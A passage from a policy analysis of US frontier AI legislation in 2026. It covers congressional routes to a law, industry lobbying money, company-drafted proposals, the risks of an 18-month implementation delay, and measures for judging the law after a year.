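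The sponsors of the Great American AI Act had trouble within their own parties too. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that Representative Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would back a bill overriding state laws. Representative Trahan agreed after Anthropic announced what its Mythos model could do in cyberattacks. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed their draft within hours of its release.

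### A caucus, a committee or the defence bill

Three House members launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November 2026. According to *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Representative George Whitesides, 2026), the caucus will endorse bipartisan bills, arrange briefings after serious incidents, and give members outside the relevant committees a way to contribute. Seven of the 26 founding members are Republicans, according to Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026). One of the three co-chairs is also a Republican.

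The caucus's main advantage is its membership, which includes sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI draft, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. A caucus can't subpoena a company or send a bill to the floor, but those sponsors would have a better chance of passing a law if they could agree on one text instead of promoting four.

Several senators want a new committee on AI. Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In November, John Hickenlooper proposed one in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, who were competing to lead the Senate's Democrats. The letter also asked for a "day-one plan" for regulation (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers and a stronger role for existing committees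 (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

The new committee's effect would depend on whether it could write bills. Hickenlooper's would "complement" existing committees, so it could hire experts and question companies, but it might only give bill sponsors one more group to consult. Senator Elissa Slotkin prefers the model of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). That committee, founded in 1946, could write legislation and dominated nuclear policy in both chambers. It also promoted the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. Legislators who copy it should leave promoting AI to another committee.

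Sponsors could also attach a measure to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. The National AI Initiative Act, which coordinates federal AI research, became law this way in January 2021, when Congress overrode President Trump's veto of the bill. But party leaders settle most additions in private and can keep a measure out. An attempt to add a clause overriding state AI laws failed in December 2025. This route suits short measures with a security purpose, such as protecting model weights or funding government testers. It is less suitable for a new licensing system, because members would have little time to examine the appeals procedure.

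### The votes available in January 2027

No federal frontier AI bill had passed by early December 2026, so sponsors will probably have to start again in January. Hashim and colleagues note that the three major bills are now similar in structure. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations, would let the government block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The sponsors can therefore start the new Congress closer to agreement than they were in the summer.

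Democrats will still need Republican votes. They could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, according to Hickenlooper's letter. That is four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate and 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Unless the president changes his mind about regulation, the most likely ways to pass a law are to write a bill he can present as his own or to add the rules to a bill he can't easily veto. Many Republicans will also ask for some preemption in return for their votes.

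Legislators have more reason to act than before. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though the question combined the two.

### Industry money

Rival political groups formed in 2025 to influence AI law. Leading the Future launched that August with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a single, light national standard. Public First, led by former representatives Brad Carson and Chris Stewart, supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, an affiliate of Public First.

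Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act who was running for Congress. An affiliate's early advertisements attacked his past work at the data company Palantir. When a campaign over AI policy uses other subjects to win votes, the result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI law. A committee can also build a good record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. The money may have more effect by discouraging legislators who see what happened to Bores from sponsoring bills.

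Representative Thomas Massie wrote in a post quoted by Newsweek that Congress will never "bite the hand that feeds it." Research supports a milder claim, that donors get more access to senior officials. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Some offices, chosen at random, were told that the people attending were political donors. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to attend those meetings. The experiment didn't measure votes, but access matters a great deal when few people in Congress understand the subject.

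### When companies write the proposals

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law based on what it calls "reverse federalism," in which Congress would adopt the common parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws and then override state laws on the same risks. Once CAISI had enough expertise, it would evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty.

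The Institute for Security and Technology critiques the plan clause by clause. It finds that "severe risk" has no definition, although the duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all depend on it. Companies would decide what to remove from their own reports, and the proposed audit wouldn't check whether they had removed too much. The institute is most concerned that Congress could override working state laws immediately, while the federal tests meant to replace them might take years to develop.

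Legislators still have good reason to ask companies to help write the law. Companies know how their models behave during training and which records their monitoring systems keep, and few legislators do. An engineer would probably have spotted that the AI Kill Switch Act arguably covers a customer-service agent that issues refunds. SB 53's central idea, the safety framework, also came from companies.

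But a company's expertise doesn't make it neutral. One of the concessions in SB 53, on stolen weights, was not really a technical correction. Proposals can also get weaker between the press release and the bill. Anthropic's June framework called for testing modelled on aviation and for government power to block or reverse a release, but its October draft bill would have required officials to persuade a court first.

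Legislators can get most of the benefit of consulting companies by asking them for facts and keeping decisions about acceptable risk for themselves. For instance, a committee could ask each developer in writing how long it takes to detect a model that leaves its test environment. It could then publish the answers without sensitive details and have government testers check them. Companies that want a clause changed could publicly submit their proposed wording and reasons.

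A legislature also needs staff who can judge the answers. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions. In a 2014 study, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that state legislators relied more on business-backed model bills where they had less time and help of their own. Even three or four engineers working for a committee could make a difference, provided they didn't all come from the companies the committee was investigating.

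### Keeping the law up to date

A statute can let an agency update the compute threshold and the list of reportable incidents, the parts of the law that will go out of date fastest. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that an agency with this freedom is always open to influence by whoever knows most about the technology. Requiring the agency to give public notice, take comments and explain its reasons in writing gives others a chance to object. These steps take time, so Congress could let the agency make an urgent change that lasts six months while it collects comments.

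Deadlines often help less than a bill's sponsors hope. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure and left an agency to define which incidents companies had to report. The institute points out that the agency still hadn't settled the definition four years later.

A statute can avoid that delay by including a definition that applies until the agency replaces it. The July 2025 version of SB 53 did this for "large developer." If the attorney general had missed the deadline for replacing that definition, it would have stayed in force, so companies would still have had a rule to follow.

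Legislative review works best when the law fixes a date and requires a response. California sets a date for the yearly review of its definitions but doesn't require the legislature to respond. A statute could require a committee hearing within 60 days of each report and a vote on any proposed change to the thresholds.

A law with an expiry clause ends unless legislators renew it. This forces them to review it, but it also lets opponents end a useful law by doing nothing. A 2015 law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks lapsed on 30 September 2025, during a dispute over government funding, and Congress didn't restore it until November. Expiry therefore suits clauses that override state law and powers open to abuse, such as the power to suspend a model. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection should continue until legislators vote to end them.

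### An 18-month delay

Representative Sara Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act as "built to adapt as the technology changes," according to her office. But most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened on 1 July 2027, they would start on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before the next presidential inauguration. A new administration could then delay or weaken them before anyone had seen them work.

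AI can change a great deal in that time, as the rise in AI-written code at Anthropic showed. The compute needed for a given level of performance would also fall, if it kept halving every eight months:

2^(18/8) ≈ 4.8

By the time the duties began, a developer could use about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train a model that matched one trained with 10^26. A compute threshold that looked sensible when Congress voted could therefore miss the newer model as soon as the duties took effect.

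The sponsors have reasons for a delay. CAISI would have to hire people and develop tests, and a government standard written in three months might be a bad one. But those reasons don't apply to the whole law, and much of it could take effect at once or within a few weeks:

- Protection for employees and contractors who report dangers.
- A ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- Incident reports, using the state definitions until an agency improves them.
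- Publication of existing safety frameworks, with unredacted copies for the regulator.
- A duty to keep logs of what internal AI agents do.
- Money and faster hiring for government testers.
- A power to suspend a model in an emergency, with prompt review by a judge.

The large developers already do much of this paperwork for California. The institute likewise thinks transparency is the part of OpenAI's plan that could start soonest, because government can copy existing forms. Outside audits could follow within a year, while government safety standards and limits on the growth of capabilities could take the full 18 months.

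### Judging the law after a year

A year without a disaster would prove little, since most years would probably pass without one anyway. Before the law takes effect, legislators should record where things stand on a few measures, and then compare:

- **Reporting:** the share of known serious incidents that officials heard about first from the developer, and the average number of days between the start of an incident and the report.
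- **Coverage:** how many of the ten most capable models, as ranked by government testers, fall under the law.
- **Effect on decisions:** how many times a test or audit led a company to delay a release, restrict a model or fix a safeguard.
- **Checking:** how many company assessments government testers repeated, and how often they reached a different result.
- **Capacity:** how many rules the agency finished on time, and how many technical posts are empty.
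- **Cost:** what the smallest covered developer spent on compliance, as a share of its revenue.
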